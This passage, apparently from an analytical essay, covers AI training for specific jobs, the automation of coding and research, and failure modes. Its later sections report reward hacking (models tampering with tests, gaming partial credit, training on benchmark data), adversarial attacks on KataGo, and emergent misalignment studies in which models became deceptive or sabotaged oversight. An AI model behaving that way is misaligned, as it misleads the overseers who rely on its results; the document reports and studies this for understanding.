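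Scores have risen quickly. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and the versions their developers trained and released averaged 51.1%. The version of *PostTrainBench* presented at ICML that year gives 27.9% for the best agent. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, list an official score of 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. In their own set-up, which gave agents extra guidance and pre-downloaded data but a slower GPU, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4%.

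Part of this progress is less impressive than it looks. Rank and colleagues expected scores to reach about 30% fairly easily, because untrained models often give the right answer in the wrong format. Just showing the untrained models a few examples raised their average score to 18.1%. Only scores well above 30% are good evidence of more difficult training.

The results also vary by subject. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol's results with SmolLM3-3B, one of the four small models. On function calling, where a model must send a correctly formatted instruction to a program, the agent's version scored 93.5% and the official one 84.0%. On creative writing, the agent's version scored 13.6% and the official one 49.2%. The agent had the advantage of training a separate copy for each benchmark, while the official model had to be good at everything at once. This advantage is fair for judging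 the coverage view, because a developer who wants a specialist for one job can use a separate copy.

Gao and colleagues also showed that developers can teach this skill through task-specific training. They turned datasets from research papers and an existing collection of tests into 281 environments in which an agent has to train a model. They then recorded sessions of stronger AI systems and kept only those that avoided common mistakes and ended with a measurably better model. After learning to imitate 324 of these sessions, a Qwen model with 35 billion weights improved from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench, slightly above the 27.8% that GPT-5.5 scored in the same set-up.

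Both checks on the sessions helped. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 53.3% after training on sessions that passed both, 30.7% when the researchers checked only for mistakes, and 26.1% when they checked only for improvement. But the checks left few sessions on difficult mathematics, because agents rarely managed to improve a model at it, and the trained Qwen model remained weak at training other models for competition mathematics.

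Automating the training saves the engineer's time, but somebody still has to supply a test. Each assignment in PostTrainBench came with a benchmark, whereas the biologist would first have to label enough slides to show whether the model works. The test data also have to be kept out of the training data. An automated judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for training on benchmark material 12 times in 84 runs. Without an independent set of slides, a laboratory might mistake a model that had memorised the test for one that could recognise macrophages.

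### Training on the problem at hand

Developers could also wait until someone has a problem, then train the model on that problem alone. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this method, test-time training, to work on image recognition by Sun and colleagues in 2020. Before their system classified an image, it was trained to predict how far a program had rotated that image. Because the program set the rotation, nobody had to label the image. This training helped the system classify corrupted images unlike those it had originally been trained on, but it couldn't teach the system to name an object it had never learned.

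Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used test-time training on much harder problems. It writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, so it could practise without a human marker. When AlphaProof couldn't solve a problem, it generated many variations, trained on them with reinforcement learning, and used what it had learned to try the original problem again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, but it needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

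*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) applied the idea to open problems in several fields. Its method, TTT-Discover, starts with an open-weight language model and a program that scores proposed solutions. The model writes 512 solutions, the program scores them, and the training algorithm updates the model's weights. The method repeats these steps 50 times, often starting from its best earlier solutions.

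Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with score R a weight of

w = e^(βR) / average of e^(βR)

where a larger β favours the best attempts more strongly. Training encourages attempts with a weight above 1 and discourages those below it (the full method also limits how far the model can drift from its starting point). Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. Comparing each with the average gives −1, 0 and +1, so the middle attempt has no effect. With β = 2, the weights minus 1 are about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60. Training now pushes the model away from the middling solution as well as the poor one.

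The method produced new best results on almost every problem the researchers tried. It wrote a program for one type of GPU that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human version. Other improvements were smaller. In a past programming contest, for example, it scored 567,062 points, compared with the human best of 566,997. Each problem cost about $500.

Training on each problem as it comes up avoids some of the need for coverage, because nobody has to predict the problem in advance. But the customer has to pay for each new problem. Spending $500 makes sense for a program that will run on thousands of GPUs, but not for an expense report. The training also produces a good solution to one problem without making the model better at the next, so it isn't the lasting on-the-job learning that Patel has in mind.

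TTT-Discover also needs a score that distinguishes slightly better attempts from slightly worse ones. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the compute needed by training only a small model that suggests changes, not the much larger one that writes the solutions, but it still needs a program that can score every candidate. A business can't get such a score for most strategic decisions, and by the time it learns how a decision turned out, it usually can't try again from the same starting point.

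### Driverless cars

Automated driving is the longest-running attempt to cover a whole occupation with targeted data. Google began its self-driving project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. Waymo's engineers have since collected data on public roads, staged unusual events on test tracks and simulated far more of them. In 2020, the company began offering the public rides without safety drivers in Phoenix. By February 2026, it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

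The cars still fail in situations that most human drivers would handle. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. A Waymo car misjudged where the pickup would go and hit it, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo corrected the software and issued a recall. Drexler's argument that a fleet can learn from one member's mistake depends on correcting the mistake before another member repeats it, which Waymo had no time to do in this case.

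Some failures happen in situations as common as meeting a school bus. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past buses that had stopped for children. The Austin school district had reported more violations after Waymo's first attempt to fix the problem.

A simple model shows why the last gaps take so long to close. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. After M million miles, the fraction that the fleet has not met is about e^(−M/100), which is 37% after 100 million miles and 5%, or about 500 kinds, after 300 million. At that point, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would meet about ten new kinds every week. Without simulation or transfer, the fleet learns about each kind only by meeting it. Simulation helps with situations that engineers think of, and transfer helps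 with those that resemble earlier ones.

Still, Waymo's cars do useful work on a large scale despite gaps like these. In its own safety studies, Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same areas. The cars can stop and get advice from a remote worker, and Waymo started in a few places it had mapped in detail before expanding. An office could use AI similarly, giving it the common cases and sending the unusual ones to a person.

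Waymo's experience suggests that the illustrative bill is too low for jobs where rare mistakes matter. In February 2026 alone, Waymo raised $16 billion for a single occupation, about two to three times the bill for all 20,000 tasks. The comparison is loose, because much of that money was for vehicles and expansion. Waymo also started long before today's broadly pretrained models existed. Most office work should be easier to cover than driving, because a mistake in a spreadsheet rarely injures anyone and a person can often correct it before it does harm.

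## Whether systems trained this way can do engineering and research

Software suits targeted training better than almost any other work. The whole job happens on a computer, so a model can practise on real programs instead of replicas. Reed points out that the code programmers post online is the work itself. Public projects also store each change, often with the reviewers' objections. A developer can run a program thousands of times from the same starting point to see whether it works.

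The checks cover only part of the job. Erdil and colleagues note that it is easy to see whether a change passes a thorough set of existing tests, but much harder to grade whether the code will be easy to maintain, whether an early decision will prove impossible to reverse, or whether the model has understood a customer who doesn't know exactly what she wants. They suggest software engineering may be among both the first and the last office jobs to be automated, because AI will take over some of its tasks long before it can do all of them.

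Machine-learning research has the same advantages, since most experiments are programs, but it also has the same gaps. Suppose a researcher wonders whether a new way of filtering training data would make small models better at arithmetic. The parts of her project differ greatly in how well a computer can check them:

| Part of the project | What an automatic check can establish | Reliable check? |
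|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Almost nothing before the answer is known | No |
| Designing the experiment | Some errors, such as test questions that leaked into the training data | Partly |
| Writing the code | Whether it passes tests and reproduces known results | Mostly |
| Running the experiment | Whether it finishes and gives the same result again | Yes |
| Interpreting the result | Whether the statistics are right, but often not whether the filter caused the gain | Partly |
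| Judging what the result is worth | Almost nothing until other people try to use it | No |

Progress has been fast on tasks whose results can be checked reliably. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. The researcher's decisions at the beginning and end of a project, about what to do and whether it was worth doing, are the hardest parts to check.

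### A port of half a million lines

The most impressive engineering result of 2026 came on a task where the work could be checked very well. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. In Rust, another language, the compiler (which turns source code into a form a computer can run) rejects code that contains many of these mistakes. But Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite it in Rust.

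Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude did it in 11 days:

1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust. Claude wrote this up as a guide.
2. Copies of Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and other copies checked their conclusions.
3. After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448. Two reviewing copies saw each change without the author's reasoning and had instructions to find out how it was wrong.
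4. Claude fixed the compiler errors, then worked through the failing tests until the whole test suite passed on all six platforms.

At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

The existing test suite did much of the checking. It makes more than a million checks on some platforms, and because it is written in TypeScript, it worked on the Rust version without changes. The job was therefore very similar to the replication training that Barnett and colleagues proposed. Sumner made the decisions that the tests didn't cover. He chose to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, and for most of the 11 days he watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point the agents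 were undoing one another's work, so he had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid the commands that caused this.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and then broke. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line both added a file to a list and checked that the addition had worked. In Zig that line always runs, but the Rust equivalent runs only in the builds developers use for debugging, so in finished builds the file was never added. In another case, the port left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

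Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product. Willison (2026) provides outside support for part of it. Sumner said Claude Code had been using the Rust version since June, and Willison found the version number of an unreleased Bun release in his copy of Claude Code. The port is strong evidence that AI can do a very large engineering job when people have already specified the result in detail, but much weaker evidence that AI could have designed Bun.

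### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Most programs have far fewer tests than Bun, and maintainers may still reject code that passes them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports the experiment behind Reed's claim about automatic graders. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

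The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as full marks, so a model whose changes win approval 34% of the time scores 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

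These models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after a review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. It differed from Claude Opus 4 mainly in writing better-quality code, which suggests that AI can improve at things the tests don't measure. METR found some evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, but the difference depended on which models it included.

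Automatic tests can also be too strict. In July 2026, OpenAI explained that programmers write tests to confirm one change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. Training a model on such tests can therefore fail to reward good work, in addition to rewarding bad work.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

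To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They accounted for company-wide trends using developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, then kept rising with use. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of which was not statistically significant. Developers also chose when to start and how heavily to use AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

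The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes also rose faster than routine maintenance. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits Patel's point that jobs depend on local knowledge, since older programs probably contain many unwritten conventions. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

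Reviewing became the main difficulty. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't later reverse a larger proportion of changes, so quality probably didn't collapse. However, He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code would be to maintain.

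Something similar is happening in public AI research projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period, in repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of requests without such traces, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for requests with them. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The review rate was below 30% for contributors the study calls "fleet operators". AI-written code can also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

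### From lines of code to released software

A merged pull request is still some distance from a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how far the gains carry through. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The estimates below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended:

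| What they counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at almost every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues explain this by saying that each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, and that neither can easily replace the other. In a standard economic formula for such cases,

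output = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here C is the amount of code, H is the human effort at the next stage, and a is the weight given to code. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily code and human effort can replace each other, and is 0 if they must be combined in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

Suppose code (C) and human effort have equal weight, and both start at 1. If AI raises C to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited code, it would reach only 1.26. Beyond 2.8, more code adds almost nothing to output because people can't turn it into products any faster.

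The number of releases is an imperfect measure, since each release may now contain more. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found that, although developers had published more new apps, there was no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of new apps never reached even a modest audience. These apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data cover only public projects and consumer apps, so they leave out much of the software businesses write for themselves.

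An earlier estimate shows a similar gap between how much code AI writes and how much it increases valuable output. According to the dataset for *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' output of online code by only 3.6%.

### The bottleneck formula

Computer engineers have a simple formula for this kind of limit, called Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

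1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a feature takes ten days, nine for writing the code and one for reviewing it, and AI makes the writing ten times as fast. The writing now takes 0.9 days and the review still takes one, so the whole job takes 1.9 days, about 5.3 times as fast as before. Even if the writing took no time, the review would still take a day, so the speed-up could never exceed tenfold.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says it has run into this limit itself and describes its shortage of human code review as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

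The formula can be too optimistic, because it assumes that people spend the time they save on the work that remains. One programmer who both writes and reviews code can do this. But suppose a team has nine people who only write code and one who only reviews it, and the reviewer is already busy. Making the writers ten times as fast won't let the team release anything sooner. To get the full 5.3-fold speedup, more than half of the team would have to become reviewers, and some of them may not know enough to review well.

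The formula can also underestimate the speed-up, because organisations can change the remaining work. If AI does a first check that cuts the human review from one day to half a day, the total falls to 1.4 days, the speed-up rises to about 7.1, and the maximum rises from 10 to 20. The company that He and colleagues studied did this by moving much of its review to automated systems. However, the formula would give the same speed-up if an organisation halved its review time by reviewing less carefully.

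The formula also compares ways of doing the same job, so it misses the gain when AI makes a new project worthwhile. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the port, so its realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old bugs. AI made the port worth doing, which was a real gain. AI also made some of the new apps easy enough to build, but few people seem to have wanted them.

### What AI companies report about their own research

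AI companies have published several measurements of their own work, and outsiders can't check most of them. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, assuming that each line of code was as useful as before. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but notes that others at METR disagree.

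For example, if research output rises with the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research. But if half the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold and research doubles. The GitHub results are a reason for even more caution, since developers there wrote 17.3 times as many lines but made only 1.3 times as many releases.

Anthropic has also tried to measure who directs the work. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The increase is very fast even if the ratings are generous. The direct effect on the company's pace could still be modest. If Claude did that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research and development would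 go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. In practice, Claude also speeds up much of the work that people lead.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's progress towards an automated researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's claim is therefore mostly about carrying out research that somebody else has defined, which is valuable but leaves out the parts of a project that have no reliable check.

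Staff surveys are even harder to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Part of that evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

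### Attempts at whole research projects

Kirgis and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result.

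This is what we would expect if AI had become good at the middle of a research project, where work can be checked, but remained weaker at the beginning and end. But two cases can't show a general limit, and researchers who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy with an approach that differs from their own. Both models were also several months old by the end of 2026, which is a long time at the current rate of progress. The test is still more informative than a company's count of merged code, because people who understood the questions judged the finished research.

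AI's work can be checked much more reliably in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with computer-checkable proofs in Lean, the language that AlphaProof used. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, people have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether the result is interesting. The count of 722 is OpenAI's own and doesn't show how many of the results matter.

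The manuscripts do show how productive a system can be when it can test its own attempts quickly and with little compute. An AI can try a thousand approaches to a proof and keep the one that works. In AI research, a system can do the same with small training experiments, but a large one may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and a method that works on small models may fail on large ones. Still, if Patel is right that AI research depends less on original questions than mathematics does, the rejected papers may be a poor guide to what a company needs, because a slightly better training recipe can be valuable even if no conference would accept a paper about it.

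### Whether the gains feed back into faster progress

More productive researchers should build better models, which should make researchers more productive again. The evidence so far suggests that this loop exists but has not produced rapid acceleration. Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. Anthropic likewise has not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

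That finding is compatible with Kwa's estimate. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI that writes code faster doesn't give them more of it. If labour and computing each account for half of research progress, as in Davidson's example, doubling the researchers' effective output raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. Multiplying their output by 2.8 raises the pace by a factor of about 1.7. To double the pace with the same computing power, the researchers would need to become four times as productive.

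Whether a speed-up of 1.4 leads to an explosion depends on how much each new generation of models adds. Suppose the first gain of 40% leads to models that add another 20 percentage points, which lead to models that add 10, and so on. Progress would then level off at 1.8 times its original pace. If each addition were at least as large as the one before, there would be no such limit. A company could see a clear benefit from AI in either case, so we can't tell from the present gains which one we are in. Measuring how the gain changes from one generation of models to the next would be more informative.

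A rising share of AI-led work, such as the jump from less than 1% to 26% in Anthropic's index, doesn't have to mean a rising pace, because AI might first take over the tasks that people found quick and easy. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop about automated research, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note that some observers see AI's growing role in company research as evidence that full automation is on the way. The results from ordinary software companies suggest caution, because at one of them AI came to write most of the code and the remaining human work became more important.

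Bottlenecks can also disappear suddenly. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times when 90% of the work is automated to 100 times at 99%. A company that automated review and experimental design after years of automating only code could therefore gain much more speed from the last few steps than from all the earlier ones. Slow progress while people still do some of the work is weak evidence about what would happen without them, although computing would still limit the pace.

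### How much targeted training contributed

These systems learned from both broad pretraining and targeted practice, and the field evidence doesn't show precisely how much each contributed. Erdil and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither could have produced the leading models alone. Without pretraining, a model would almost never complete a programming task, so there would be almost no successes to reward during practice.

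The Bun port probably drew on both pretraining and practice. One of Claude's reviewers noticed that the new code would free a piece of memory while another library was still using it, because that library closes its connections slightly later than the code assumed. Documentation and forum posts discuss this kind of detail, so the knowledge most likely came from pretraining. Knowing such facts doesn't make a model keep working through hundreds of failing tests, but the experiments on Kimi K2.7 Code suggest that practice helps.

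The results also came partly from people and the software around the model. Sumner designed the division between authors and reviewers, and he fixed the process when it failed. The developers He and colleagues studied increased their output by only about 12% at first, but had roughly doubled it after nine months of use. They may have learned to use the tools better, but Anthropic also released stronger models during those months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects.

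AI does best where a test can grade the work and worse where a maintainer or a fellow researcher has to judge it, which fits the idea that models improve most at what they can practise. But pretraining could produce the same pattern, because the internet contains a vast amount of finished code and, as Forethought notes, much less material that demonstrates good research taste. A model might judge research poorly because it lacked practice, because it had read few good examples, or both.

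In engineering, targeted practice on top of broad pretraining has worked well enough to change how companies operate. This supports the coverage view, though in the field that suits it best. In research, developers can probably train agents to run and analyse experiments in the same way, but they have not yet shown that this training produces good judgement about which experiments to run. If it doesn't, Davidson's plan will depend on people supplying that judgement for longer, or on AI making up for it by running a very large number of cheap experiments.

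## Failures that gaps in competence cause

Researchers know about some gaps, such as poor judgement about experiments, but miss others because a system performs so well elsewhere that nobody thinks to look for them.

When an accountant handles a complicated merger well, her employer can safely assume that she can also read an invoice, because she had to learn that before she could work on mergers. A model may have learned the two skills from separate exercises, or learned only one of them, and its work on the merger doesn't show which. People who judge the model as they would a colleague will trust it with tasks it never practised.

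Tests don't always correct this impression. Developers often test a model on tasks held back from training, but Mehta and colleagues point out that these tasks share the tools, templates and graders of the rest, so a model can pass by exploiting the same quirks. In their office study, scores on 40 held-back tasks rose by 17.5 points, more than on any outside benchmark.

Repairing the failures that testing finds also leaves the remaining ones in untested cases. Suppose a job involves 1,000 kinds of case and a model fails at 50 of them, spread evenly. If its developer tests 900 kinds and repairs every failure, about five remain, all among the 100 untested kinds. The model now passes every test, but its customers don't know where it will fail.

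### How superhuman Go programs lose

The clearest example comes from the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict how it would reply. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

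The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo played without searching ahead. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

Yet the adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges, in which a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring and is in danger of capture. People can easily learn to see this danger. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would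 beat practically anyone.

In these defeats, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019 to practise and to analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

### Repairs that fixed only the known attack

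The ring was the second weakness the team found. An earlier adversary got KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind, though only when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule against this, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But when they trained a new adversary against the repaired program, the new one learned to use the ring.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix the ring weakness by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from dangerous positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against that version with a slight variation on the same trick, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

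Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The table gives the attackers' win rates, though the amount of search varied between tests:

| Defence | Attacks known beforehand | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from dangerous positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | A few per cent | 90% |
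| A different network design | 2.5% | 78% |

Each defence worked much better against old attacks than new ones. KataGo was trained on many examples of the dangerous position but didn't learn the general lesson, which a person can explain to a novice. This is a failure of transfer within a single game. Developers who patch an office model after each complaint could likewise find that the next complaint is a slight variation on the last.

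Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays against copies of itself may rarely reach the positions that would expose its mistake. The network design doesn't seem to be the cause, since a program with a very different design had the same weakness.

Patching did make attacks require more computing. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training a Go program on a large enough collection of attacks might protect it fully. However, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender on them.

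These defeats also required someone to search for the weakness. A payroll system with no opponent might run for years without receiving an input that exposes a similar weakness, whereas fraudsters profit from finding one in a system that screens insurance claims.

### What imperfect graders teach

A gap in a grader can be worse than a gap in the training tasks, because the model may learn to exploit it. Barber and Denain report that their interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

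The algorithm reinforces whatever scores above average. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt at a coding task 95% of the time and succeeds in 20% of those attempts. In the other 5% it tampers with the tests, which always works. The average score is

0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24

Honest attempts score 0.20 on average, slightly below this, while cheating scores 1. Training therefore makes cheating more likely and honest work slightly less likely. The problem is worse on hard tasks, which developers most want models to do. If honest attempts succeed only 2% of the time and the model cheats once in 100 attempts, about a third of the rewarded attempts are cheats.

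A model can also exploit a reward without breaking any rule. In the office study, Mehta and colleagues at first rewarded opening portions of each attempt separately. The model learned to produce openings that scored well instead of finishing the task, so the researchers switched to one reward for the whole attempt. Even then, an attempt that met none of a task's requirements could earn 0.40 out of 1 by making six tool calls, using several different tools and ending normally. This partial credit could teach a model to make tool calls that don't help complete the task.

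From the scores alone, a developer can't tell this kind of learning from real improvement. Worse, the habit may spread to other work.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code contained an unmentioned security flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model began to praise Nazis, give dangerous medical advice and lie about facts, although nothing in the training data concerned these subjects. About 20% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, meaning roughly harmful or malicious. This rose to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

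Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. One used the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The effect therefore seems to come from what the answers imply about the assistant, since someone who secretly hands over unsafe code probably has other bad intentions.

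*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on incorrect advice in any one field caused broad misalignment, while training on correct advice didn't. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect.

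Anthropic studied the same danger in more realistic conditions in November 2025. Dubiński and colleagues report that models that learned to reward hack in Anthropic's production reinforcement-learning setting also became misaligned elsewhere. Further safety training on conversations removed this misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

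Anthropic reduced misalignment by 75–90% by telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. This presumably worked because a model that cheats with permission is less likely to associate cheating with being malicious. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

OpenAI found a milder effect in its own test of reward hacking. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on the main measure of broad misalignment. Reward hacking can therefore lead to other bad behavior without making a model broadly misaligned.

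### Why dispositions may spread further than skills

In tests by Hu and colleagues, training models on mathematics barely improved their performance in law and medicine. But training GPT-4o on a few thousand flawed programs changed what it said about money and politics. Legal questions require facts that mathematics doesn't teach. GPT-4o, however, had already encountered many kinds of characters in pretraining, including liars and criminals, so a little more training may be enough to make it act like one of them.

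OpenAI's experiments support this explanation. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the normal model misbehave, and weakening it improved the misaligned models' behaviour. A grader's score also contains very little information, so reinforcement learning probably brought out something the model had already learned.

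Useful dispositions can spread in the same way. In the study by Mehta and colleagues, the habit of checking one's work carried over from office tasks to software, and that habit is closer to a disposition than to a body of knowledge. The comparison with skills is still rough, because a percentage of malicious answers and a gain on a law test measure different things. But it suggests that a developer who trains a model on thousands of separate tasks can't assume that a few bad ones will do only local damage. This risk is different from interference between skills, which is the main concern of the coverage view.

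### Objections to the experiments

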